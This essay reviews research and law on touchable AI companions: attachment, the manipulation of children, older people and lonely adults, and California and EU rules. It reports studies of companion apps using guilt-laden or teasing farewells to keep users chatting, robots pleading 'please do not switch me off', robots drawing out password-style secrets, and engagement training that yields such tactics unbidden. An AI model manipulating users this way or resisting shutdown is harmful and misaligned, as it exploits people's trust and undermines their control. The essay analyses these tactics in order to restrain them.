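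The children could still hold Moxie after the shutdown but would lose its conversation and movement, so their tears are weak evidence that its body created the bond. Adults have grieved in much the same way when companies closed or altered companion apps, which have no body. Still, a body may matter after the conversations end. Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. Eighteen of them kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, and they displayed it and continued to charge it.

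### Children

An experiment published by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues in 2018 directly measured children's susceptibility to robots. Adults and children judged the lengths of lines after several small humanoid robots had all given the same wrong answer. The robots did not sway adults, although a group of people did. Children aged seven to nine answered 87 per cent of questions correctly on their own but only 75 per cent with the robots.

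That is a considerable effect for an easy task, and the children had some reason to know the robots were wrong. But the robots were a group, hard-bodied and unfamiliar to the children. The experiment shows that children can yield to robots without being attached to them, but not whether a soft body or a year of friendship would make them yield more. It also did not test robots on a screen, so the effect may not depend on physical presence.

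Jiang and colleagues cite research in which most children attributed mental states and moral standing to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Yang and colleagues argue that a physical robot is easy to believe in because children more readily believe in a new kind of creature when they meet it in a real-world setting than in a fantastical one. This could plausibly make an AI with a body more convincing to a child, but the research behind the argument wasn't about robots.

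There is much less evidence about younger children. Cambridge University researchers observed a small group of three- to five-year-olds with Gabbo, a cuddly toy containing an OpenAI chatbot. According to Nation News' *Researchers want tighter rules for AI toys for children* (2026), they found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide, none of which focused on toddlers themselves. In Galaxus' *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, one of the researchers, Emily Goodacre, worries that children may tell the toy rather than an adult about their feelings, and get comfort from neither. It is reasonable to assume that children this age are more susceptible to a touchable AI, but nobody appears to have tested this.

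### Older people

Research on older people mostly examines whether they will accept a companion and feel better for it. In Singapore, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon face. 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that people were more willing to use the chatbot if it seemed authentic and the conversation felt close. After the researchers controlled for that closeness, people who found the chatbot more humanlike were less willing to use it.

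This is a small point in favour of robot seals over humanlike dolls, since the seals don't imitate people. It also counts against the idea that older people are easily fooled by anything that acts human. But being willing to use a chatbot is different from being susceptible to its advice. The same limit applies to *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026), which studied whether older people in Britain and Japan found a talking robot acceptable, not whether it worked.

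People can get some relief from loneliness without a companion they can touch. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo for three months. They became slightly less lonely, and the improvement was greater with a video model. One man used his to call his niece. A device may help people more by connecting them to their relatives than by replacing company.

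Dementia is a stronger reason for concern than age. Remembering that a robot doesn't care may be an owner's best protection against its apparent affection, and someone with a failing memory has less of that protection. This argument seems sound, but the Paro trials measured mood, stress, engagement and loneliness, not whether residents would do what a robot asked. Paro can't ask for anything in words, so a talking companion could pose risks that those trials could not detect.

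### Lonely adults

Trials show that chatbots without bodies can give lonely people some relief, though the results conflict. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial that assigned half of its 120 severely lonely students to use the app.

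In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry each day. Texting the chatbot did not match the benefits of texting a fellow student. However, the students with human partners had briefly met their partner in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

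Li suggests in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that the chatbot users missed having someone to care for. A robot pet that seems to need its owner might fill that gap, as Turkle's account of nurturing implies. Apps can also seem to need their users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe AI companions that expressed needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it.

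These studies measured relief or described relationships, but did not test whether lonely people are easier to influence. They plausibly are, since someone with few friends has fewer people with whom to check a companion's advice. Khan and Blagrove add that fatigue, illness and unfamiliar surroundings, as well as danger, lead people to seek security from others. A companion in the bed at night is well placed to provide it. But greater susceptibility among lonely adults remains an assumption. PhillyVoice reports that a Stanford analysis of more than 1,000 Character.AI users found poor well-being among people with small social networks who sought virtual friends, though unhappy people may be more likely to look for a chatbot in the first place.

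### From attachment to influence

The amplification view is right only if attachment makes people more compliant or easier to persuade. Testing this requires measuring both attachment and influence in the same people, which few studies do.

| Study | Body | Measure of the bond | Measure of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | None | Sadness when conversations end | Self-reported reliance, including acting on advice |
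| *From Reliance to Overreliance* | None | Emotional dependence in chats | Deference to the AI's judgement |
| Hoffmann and Krämer | Nao | Closeness after one conversation | Interest in a course |
| Willemse and van Erp | Nao | Attachment after one session | Donations and extra time |

The studies that used a physical body lasted a single session, while those of longer relationships involved disembodied companions. No known study combines a lasting bond, a touchable body and a request that the owner has reason to refuse.

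*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations between people and AI companions. Three of the most common patterns were seeking comfort from the AI, trusting its personal advice, and letting it decide emotional questions, such as whether the user was overthinking a relationship problem. Dependence and deference both occur, but counting them in transcripts can't show that one causes the other. Attachment also doesn't always make users docile. One user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity and became angry when it replied by asking for the user's name.

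Kirk and colleagues provide the best test because they randomly assigned people to conditions. The relationship-seeking versions of the model increased both sadness at parting and reliance, as the amplification view predicts. But they raised reliance by only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, less than half their effect on sadness. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance more, by 8.6 points, and Kirk and colleagues report no corresponding increase in sadness. If attachment were the main cause of reliance, the two should have risen together more closely. This favours the sceptical view, although reliance was self-reported and relying on good advice does no harm.

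In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) had an AI assistant argue against expert recommendations in an experiment with 407 people. Those who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but making its conversation warmer did not increase persuasion through trust. Trust and persuasion may therefore be linked because some people are more inclined than others both to trust an AI and to agree with it.

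Attachment may still matter, mainly for requests that concern the relationship itself, such as to stay a little longer, come back tomorrow or renew the subscription. People who are devoted to their dogs get up early to walk them and pay large vet's bills. An attached owner might likewise pay to keep a robot running while ignoring its opinions about politics. Kirk's results fit this pattern, since participants who were sadder when their conversations ended also had a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

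## How a touchable companion could manipulate its user

If attachment matters mainly for requests about the relationship, a touchable companion would probably manipulate how long its owner stays, what they confide and whether they renew. The table grades the evidence for six possible routes. "Tested with robots" means that someone has run a relevant experiment, not that the route works.

| Route | Who would gain | Evidence |
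|---|---|---|
| Timing a touch to a request | The maker, or an advertiser | Touch tested with robots, timing untested |
| Giving or withholding warmth and movement as a reward | The maker | Untested |
| Showing distress when the user leaves or switches it off | The maker | Switching off tested with robots, goodbyes only in apps |
| Drawing out secrets through closeness | The maker, advertisers, thieves | Tested with robots, though rarely with closeness varied |
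| Reading mood from grip, stroking or pulse | The maker, advertisers | Untested |
| Selling through a trusted body | The maker, and sellers who pay it | Tested with robots, but not with ones people own |

### Touch, reward and mood

If a touch makes people more agreeable, the effect probably fades quickly, so a manipulative robot would make its request during the touch or just after it. A robot pet might rest a paw on its owner's arm while mentioning that the subscription ends tomorrow. In Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment, a robot suggested an English course while patting students on the hand, and more of them were interested than students it didn't touch. But no group heard the suggestion several minutes after a pat. An experiment that isolated timing would have to give everyone the same pats and vary when the robot made its request.

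Warmth and movement could serve as rewards, because people tend to repeat whatever gets a pleasant response, often without noticing. Casio's Moflin already works a little like this, because its simulated mood depends on how its owner treats it. A manipulative product could use the same mechanism to make money. It might warm up and nestle closer during a paid activity, then lie cool and still when its owner skipped one.

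Nobody appears to have tested whether a touchable companion could manipulate its user. Research on physical warmth gives little reason to think that warmth alone would change anyone's behaviour. But losing an expected response may affect users more than getting it, since people judged a hugging robot less caring when it let go too soon.

A companion could also use its sensors to choose when to make a request. A tight grip, hurried stroking or a fast pulse might indicate that the owner is tense, and tired or distracted people are less likely to weigh arguments. A robot that detected a tight grip at one in the morning could offer a paid relaxation programme. The owner would see this as a friend's concern, even though the maker had timed the offer for when they were least likely to refuse. No known experiment has tested whether such timing makes requests more successful, and a robot might often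 misread a grip.

The closest evidence concerns other kinds of personal information. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play a care robot talking to a fictional patient who refused to go to physiotherapy. They scripted the patient's lines and varied the information given to the model. Twenty-seven observers found the robot more persuasive when the model was given the patient's age, 85, and former job as an administrative assistant. Giving it information about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because its training had already covered them. But the observers only rated someone else's conversation, so the study didn't test whether the robot could change a real patient's decision.

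Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) suggest in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* that an agent that can detect emotion in a user's voice or face may respond with more empathy and so gain more trust. A user's grip would be another signal of emotion, one that only a companion with a body could detect.

### Making it hard to say goodbye

The best evidence on any of these routes comes from apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell lets the software detect that a user is about to leave while it can still try to keep them there.

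To test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or claiming to need them. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

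An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. After chatting for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
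| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A claim to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint had a large effect (d = 1.02 for time), and all five tactics kept people significantly longer than the plain goodbye did. The hint worked through curiosity and the other tactics partly through anger, and anger led people to write more without staying longer. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Many people were being polite. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent did so courteously or softened their exit in some other way.

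The most effective tactic kept participants for only 82 extra seconds. They were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have had nowhere else to be. People who need to be somewhere would probably be harder to delay.

A touchable companion seems best suited to looking needy, by whimpering or clinging, yet the needy reply gained the least time of the tactics tested, and guilt explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt may require an established relationship. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, they found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but they did not vary the length for the needy reply, and a 15-minute conversation is a poor substitute for a year-long relationship. Companions present themselves as needing care as well as giving it, according to the HBS AI Institute's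 *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. A long-term owner may therefore feel responsible for one in a way that a paid participant does not.

A robot with arms could also grab its owner's arm and hold on for a few seconds longer than the owner wanted. In the app, the grab was only a line of text, and a third of the people who kept writing after it reacted with discomfort or annoyance. No experiment has tested whether physically holding on would keep people from leaving.

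### Pleading to stay on

Experiments on switching robots off do involve a body. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

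Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't, a difference of 28 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 13 to 42). Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

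The plea clearly changed what people did, but affection for the robot seems to have had little influence. Half of the participants had met a chatty version that joked about eating a pizza as big as itself, and the other half had met a businesslike version. Which version they met made no significant difference to how many left the robot on. Among people who heard the plea and switched the robot off anyway, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer (14.4 seconds compared with 6.2), perhaps because they didn't expect an emotional outburst from it. Participants also gave up nothing by leaving the robot on.

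In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) made compliance a little harder to justify by having the experimenter tell 106 people at the start to turn the robot off when they finished. When the robot asked them not to, 33 per cent left it on. Everyone heard the request, so the experiment can't show how many would have left the robot on without it, but Horstmann's result suggests very few. People with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply, which is a concern because people who buy companions presumably like robots.

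Őrsi's team describes an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people played a game with a robot called iCat. They were then asked to switch it off, which they understood would erase its memory and personality. Everyone did so, but they took almost three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable.

None of these experiments compared the robot with a voice from a loudspeaker, so the words alone may explain the plea's effect. The commercial version would be a plea not to cancel a subscription. An owner has more reason to refuse that plea, because agreeing means paying every month instead of leaving a robot on for a few minutes.

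### Secrets and locked doors

People confide in those they feel close to, and a companion that shares a bed or an armchair has plenty of chances to ask questions. It might ask for the name of its owner's first pet, a common password-reset question. The maker could use the answers for advertising, and a thief who took control of the robot could use them to open an account. Shiomi and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a robot bear that hugged them back, which is the most direct evidence that physical closeness encourages people to confide.

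Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, examined what a hacked robot could obtain. In one of their three proof-of-concept studies, a social robot made friendly conversation to draw out details such as people's date of birth, first car and favourite colour. All but one participant gave some away, at about one item a minute, according to Global Security Mag's *Social exposure*. That is fast, but many people would tell a friendly stranger their favourite colour. The study shows that a robot can collect such details, but not that its body makes people disclose more than they would to a chatbot.

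In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot, iCub, follow a method that human con artists use. The robot first asked people private questions, then built trust by giving reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and finally encouraged them to gamble their winnings. People disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled. Aroyo and colleagues attribute this to rapport and trust, but trust built during the treasure hunt can't explain the answers to the private questions, which came earlier. It could explain the gambling, which is closer to how a companion might manipulate its user after months of good advice.

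Robots have also persuaded people to let them into buildings. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard. A hidden operator made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier.

| Robot and passers-by | Let the robot in |
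|---|---|
| Plain robot, person alone | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Plain robot, group | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot delivering cookies, person alone | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The cookies and the name of an invented delivery company made people on their own 57 percentage points more likely to let the robot in, with a 95 per cent interval of about 31 to 84. Of the 15 individuals and groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in, although some may have thought of the danger only when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Similarly, staff in the Ghent study readily accepted the robot when it carried a pizza box.

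A robot doesn't seem to be unusually good at getting people to let it through a secure door. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 American aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The robot wasn't soft or warm, and it was unfamiliar to the students. It got through the door because it had a believable reason for being there, and a companion in someone's home already has one.

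### Do people see through a robot that sells?

A companion could also use the trust it has earned in one role to influence its user in another. For example, a robot that has calmed its owner every night for a year might recommend a sleep supplement whose manufacturer pays the robot's maker. That history of comfort may make the advice feel reliable, even though it isn't evidence that the supplement works.

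Sceptics of the amplification view can reply that people recognise a sales pitch, and that a humanlike body may even make them warier. Two papers offer evidence for this. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on sales staff. When humanlike service robots tried to persuade customers, they seemed less sincere, which damaged customers' attitudes and behaviour towards the robots. In *Too good to be true* (2024), passers-by turned down a robot's free gift because they suspected bad intentions.

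The reply is strong for a robot in a shop, where everyone knows what a salesperson wants. It is weaker at home, where an owner may see no sales motive in a robot pet that leads them to the sofa or a doll that asks about their day. Young children and people with dementia may not recognise a sales motive even when it is obvious. A harmless role can also remove suspicion, as it did for the Harvard robot, which most people let in once it appeared to be delivering food.

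Recognising a tactic may not be enough to protect people from it either. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange in which a companion replied to a goodbye, and asked how they would react. People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The needy and arm-grabbing replies also made them much more inclined to stop using the app, scoring 70 and 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for the neutral reply. The hint that the companion had one more thing to say scored 43, not significantly different from neutral. That tactic had kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment, but people in this one apparently thought it too mild to be a reason to quit the app.

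Resistance therefore probably protects people best against crude manipulation. A robot that begs its user to buy a supplement may well repel them, but one that mentions at bedtime that it has heard about something that helps people sleep would be harder to resent.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

In the simplest case, a company decides to manipulate its users. An employee writes an instruction such as "when the user says goodbye, act hurt", and the companion follows it. The company can aim the tactic at particular people or products. The instruction is also a record that an investigator could find and the company could delete.

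A system trained to maximise engagement could arrive at the same behaviour with no such instruction. Suppose that a companion at first answers half of all goodbyes plainly and half with a hint that it has more to say. After each update, the odds of each reply change in proportion to how many seconds it kept people. The update rule is invented, but if the replies keep people for 16 and 98 seconds, as they did in the experiment, the share of goodbyes that receive the hint after one update and after two is:

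$$\frac{98}{98 + 16} \approx 0.86 \qquad \frac{98^2}{98^2 + 16^2} \approx 0.97$$

Real training is messier and people would tire of the trick, but the process doesn't require anyone to understand why the hint works. Everyone involved may have asked only for a companion people want to talk to.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know what produced the farewells in their audit. Possible causes they mention are developers' instructions, optimisation and side effects of fine-tuning. On Character.ai, where users create the characters, some of the clinging farewells may also come from a persona another user wrote. Flourish has different incentives from the other five apps because it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. The audit found no manipulative farewells from Flourish, which fits the idea that commercial pressure matters, but one app is a very small comparison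 group.

No known study has trained a touchable companion for engagement and observed what it learned. If a company did this, the body would make any manipulation harder to detect. De Freitas and colleagues could find manipulative farewells by reading them, but a transcript would not show that a robot had learned to shiver when its owner put it down. The maker also couldn't easily rule out such behavior in advance. Vonschallen and colleagues point out in their theory of persuasive agents that developers can't fully predict what a generative model will do and can only steer it indirectly, for instance through its instructions and training data. In the physiotherapy dialogues, the model had instructions to persuade but generated its own arguments.

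Distress can arise even when nobody has optimised a robot to cause it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, then asked them to turn it off. For half of them, the motors all cut out at once, as they do by default, and the arm collapsed. The robot made no plea, but 17 of these 20 students described the collapse negatively, often as dying. Only three of the other 20, who saw the arm fold itself up before losing power, described its shutdown negatively. The students had already pressed the switch, so the experiment doesn't show that the collapse would deter anyone from turning the robot off, but an owner who had seen it once might hesitate the next time.

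The harm to the owner may be the same whether a manager ordered the manipulation or training produced it. Deliberate manipulation is probably the greater danger when someone wants something specific, such as a password or a vote, because training for engagement alone doesn't reward a system for obtaining it. Training for engagement could affect more people, since it may produce manipulation even at companies that would never order it. It may also favour the tactics that people resist least. A company that tracked cancellations as well as time spent would find that needy replies drive customers away, and its system would learn to stop using them but keep using the hint.

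## Design and legal limits on touchable companions

Training can make an AI manipulative even if no one at the company asked for it, so a company's promise not to order manipulation gives owners limited protection. Lawmakers, campaigners and designers have proposed three other approaches: keeping conversational AI out of touchable bodies for some users, building restraints into the product, or telling buyers what they are getting and letting them choose.

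### Ban, restrain or disclose

California's legislature passed a four-year ban on selling children's toys that contain companion chatbots, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly according to LegiScan's *CA SB867*. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that toy safety rules are outdated and that companies should not test new products on children. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions toys that gave explicit sexual advice and explained how to find knives and matches at home.

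The problem with those toys was what they said, and a better filter might fix that. No experiment has shown that a soft body makes children easier to influence, so any argument against the body itself has to be precautionary. Young children have trouble recognising a sales motive, and an adult can't easily undo a child's bond with a toy once it has formed.

The research on comfort offers a better argument for a ban. In Moyle's trial, Paro, a robotic seal, soothed care-home residents about as well switched off as it did switched on. If comfort comes mostly from holding something soft, and influence mostly from conversation, then a child loses little when a toy bear can't talk. The same reasoning applies to people with dementia, who can have the seal without a chatbot.

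The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in its testimony *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that a ban would discourage investment and deny children technology that could benefit them. Sceptics of embodiment could add that banning a chatbot bear leaves the same chatbot on the family tablet. That objection is fair for a twelve-year-old but weaker for a three-year-old, who is much more likely to take a bear to bed than to open a chatbot app.

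Those who prefer restraints want to keep the product and remove its worst behaviour. *AI-Powered Teddy Bears for Kids Are Here* (Prada, 2026) reports on an essay by researchers at Curtin and Deakin universities in Australia, who ask for supervision, digital literacy and stronger safeguards but don't call for bans. OpenAI took a similar position on a second Californian law, which restricts how companion chatbots may behave with children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI gains from continued access, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Its practical weakness is that someone has to know which restraints work and be able to check that a robot follows them.

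Disclosure and choice suit adults best. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, and an adult may reasonably decide these are worth some risk. But disclosure helps only if people can act on what they know. In the farewell experiments, the tactic that kept people longest didn't make them want to quit the app.

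These positions are compatible, since they can apply to different people. A single policy could exclude small children, put limits on every product and still leave adults free to buy one.

### Seven restraints

| Restraint | What it would prevent | Cost in comfort | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No touch alongside a request or sale | A hug that helps to win agreement | Almost none | No, though small studies compare touch with no touch |
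| No simulated distress at parting | Delay through politeness, anger or guilt | Some, for owners who like to be missed | Yes in apps, only partly in robots |
| User control of heat and touch | Unwanted contact, and warmth as a reward | Probably a gain | Not as a protection against influence |
| Reminders that it is a machine | Belief that the robot really cares | Some, if badly timed | No known test with a touchable companion |
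| No advertising | Sellers paying for access to an owner's trust | None, but the product may cost more | No known test |
| Touch data kept on the device | Sale or theft of intimate records | None | Inspectors can check it without an experiment |
| A plan for shutdown | Sudden loss of the companion | None, but the maker must pay for it | No known test |

A rule against combining touch with selling has to cover touch that the owner starts as well as touch that the robot starts, because owners hold most of these products themselves. The rule could bar the robot from mentioning anything that earns its maker money while someone is holding it and for ten minutes afterwards. Ten minutes is a guess, since nobody has measured how long the effect of a touch lasts. If the rule covered only things that earn the maker money, a care robot could still hold someone's hand while reminding them to take their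 tablets.

The rule on parting has better evidence. In the app experiment, every manipulative reply kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. But a ban only on displays of distress would miss the tactic that kept people longest, which was hinting that the companion had one more thing to say. A broader rule would allow the companion one plain farewell, with no new speech or movement after it. A robot pet could still greet its owner at the door, preserving some of the pleasure of being missed.

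Designers should also consider how a machine powers down. Far fewer students described the industrial robot arm's shutdown negatively when it folded itself up first than when it collapsed. A gentle shutdown is one of the few restraints researchers have tried on a physical machine, and it takes nothing away from the user.

To give owners control over heat and touch, a companion would need a heater they can switch off and arms that open whenever they pull away, with no charge for either. People thought a hugging robot was less caring when it let go too soon, so letting owners decide when a hug ends should make it more comforting. This control won't necessarily make them less open to influence, because people may still respond to warmth they have chosen.

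Reminding owners that a touchable companion isn't human adds nothing when the product is a furry bear, because nobody mistakes it for a person. Owners are more likely to think, mistakenly, that it cares about them. To address that mistake, the robot could state just before a purchase that it is a machine and that its maker earns money if the owner says yes. This reminder should help most if touch persuades people through the meaning they give it. Researchers could test the reminder by giving it to a random half of owners and comparing how many in each group accept the offer.

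The record of companion apps offers the clearest case for limits on advertising and data use. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge writing in a law journal, calls these apps some of the biggest offenders in using data for tracking and sharing it with advertisers. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined the policies of six romantic AI platforms and found that they often treated intimate disclosures as reusable data, with broad permission to store, analyse and train models on them. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that every companion app it examined mentioned using data for AI training.

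Keeping touch data on the device stops a company from selling it, but not from exploiting it. A program inside the robot could time a sales offer to the owner's mood without sending any readings to the maker. Preventing this requires limiting the robot's use of touch data to purposes such as moving safely and responding to a hug, as well as limiting where it stores the data.

A shutdown plan would cover notice to owners, software that works without the company's servers, and deletion of the data on those servers. Families who owned a Moxie got such software only after the company ran out of money, and it came without technical support. Funding the plan in advance need not be expensive. If a robot's servers cost $2 a month, a reserve to run them for a year would add $24 to its price. The reserve would work only if the company's creditors couldn't claim it.

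### What RealDoll promises

RealDoll promises one of these restraints, local storage of data. Its president, Ennis, told SEXTECHGUIDE that all data stays on the user's own device, not in the cloud, and that the company does not read conversations. She mentioned one exception, a count of the owner's physical interactions, which the company would be able to read.

For a sex doll, that count is a record of sexual activity. It is also touch data, the category where having a body creates a new privacy risk. A count updated daily would show when the owner used the doll as well as how often. Buyers would want to know whether the company needs the count, perhaps for maintenance, and whether they can turn it off.

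The doll will share its memory with other devices. A system could do this without a company server, but it would be harder to build and verify. The company is also developing cameras for the heads, which have none yet, and a camera would collect far more data than a count.

An owner should want such promises in a contract. The Mozilla Foundation's *Realdoll X*, an undated review of an earlier product, found a privacy policy for the website but none for the doll or the app that controlled it. Local storage also creates a safety risk, because a company that can't see conversations can't notice that an owner is suicidal. The software on the device therefore has to detect a crisis and suggest where to get help.

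Some of the new robots will also be able to give spoken lessons about sexual consent. These lessons may affect how owners treat other people, but they do not limit how the robot influences its owner.

### What Character.AI sold

Character.AI, the company behind an app for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its sale shows that intimate records can be auctioned when the company holding them runs out of money. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the records covered more than 21 million American accounts, a tenth of them registered to minors. They included private chats, location-related data and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

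Users had some reason to expect privacy. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups that tested it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). State attorneys general set nine conditions for handling user data, but Rijo found none of them in the company's 48-page form for bidders (2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

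The first named bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge required disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections, according to Hong, and 42 attorneys general objected.

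Smirks and Pangs won the auction, raising its bid from $10 million to more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company states that the buyer will keep the platform running and receive user information, so people can still reach their characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court must approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

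Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and the distinction matters to adults who want to keep their companions. But two of the restraints above conflict here. Continuing the relationship requires giving its history to a company the user doesn't know, while withholding the history protects the user but presumably ends the relationship. Adults' histories are handed over and minors' are withheld, apparently without either group having a say.

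A touchable companion that ran entirely on its own hardware could avoid the conflict, because a bankrupt maker would have little user data to sell and the robot would keep working. If RealDoll's account of how it stores data is accurate, a buyer of the company would get the interaction counts but not the conversations.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, where this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An effect on behaviour is enough, even without intent, so the ban could cover manipulation that emerged from training.

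Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. One of the guidelines' examples is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Spending a few euros on an upgrade would be very unlikely to count as significant harm, but months of spending or a damaging dependence might.

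California has one relevant law in force and two on the way. SB 243, the companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to identify the chatbot as artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. For users known to be minors, it also requires periodic reminders to take a break, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

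California's governor signed the toy ban, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. It contains no start date or urgency clause, so by the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it expires on 1 January 2031. An earlier version covered toys for anyone under 18. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". The ban would still apply to a bear designed for these children's play if the company called it a family assistant.

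The ban covers only toys that contain a chatbot with a natural language interface that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Moflin understands no words, so even a version for children would probably fall outside the ban. RealDoll's products fall outside it because they are for adults. The ban prohibits making and selling such toys but not using them, so a child who receives a talking bear this Christmas can legally keep using it.

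The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on the same day. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Operators that admit users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
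- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

By default, the chatbot must also forget earlier conversations, send no push notifications, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. This ban should cover pulse or grip readings that the operator can link to the child. Larger companies will have to undergo independent audits, the first by 2029.

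Adam's Law deletes the special duties that SB 243 imposes for known minors. Nothing delays that deletion, so it should take effect in January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until six months later. Children who use companion apps, or talking toys they already own, may therefore have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

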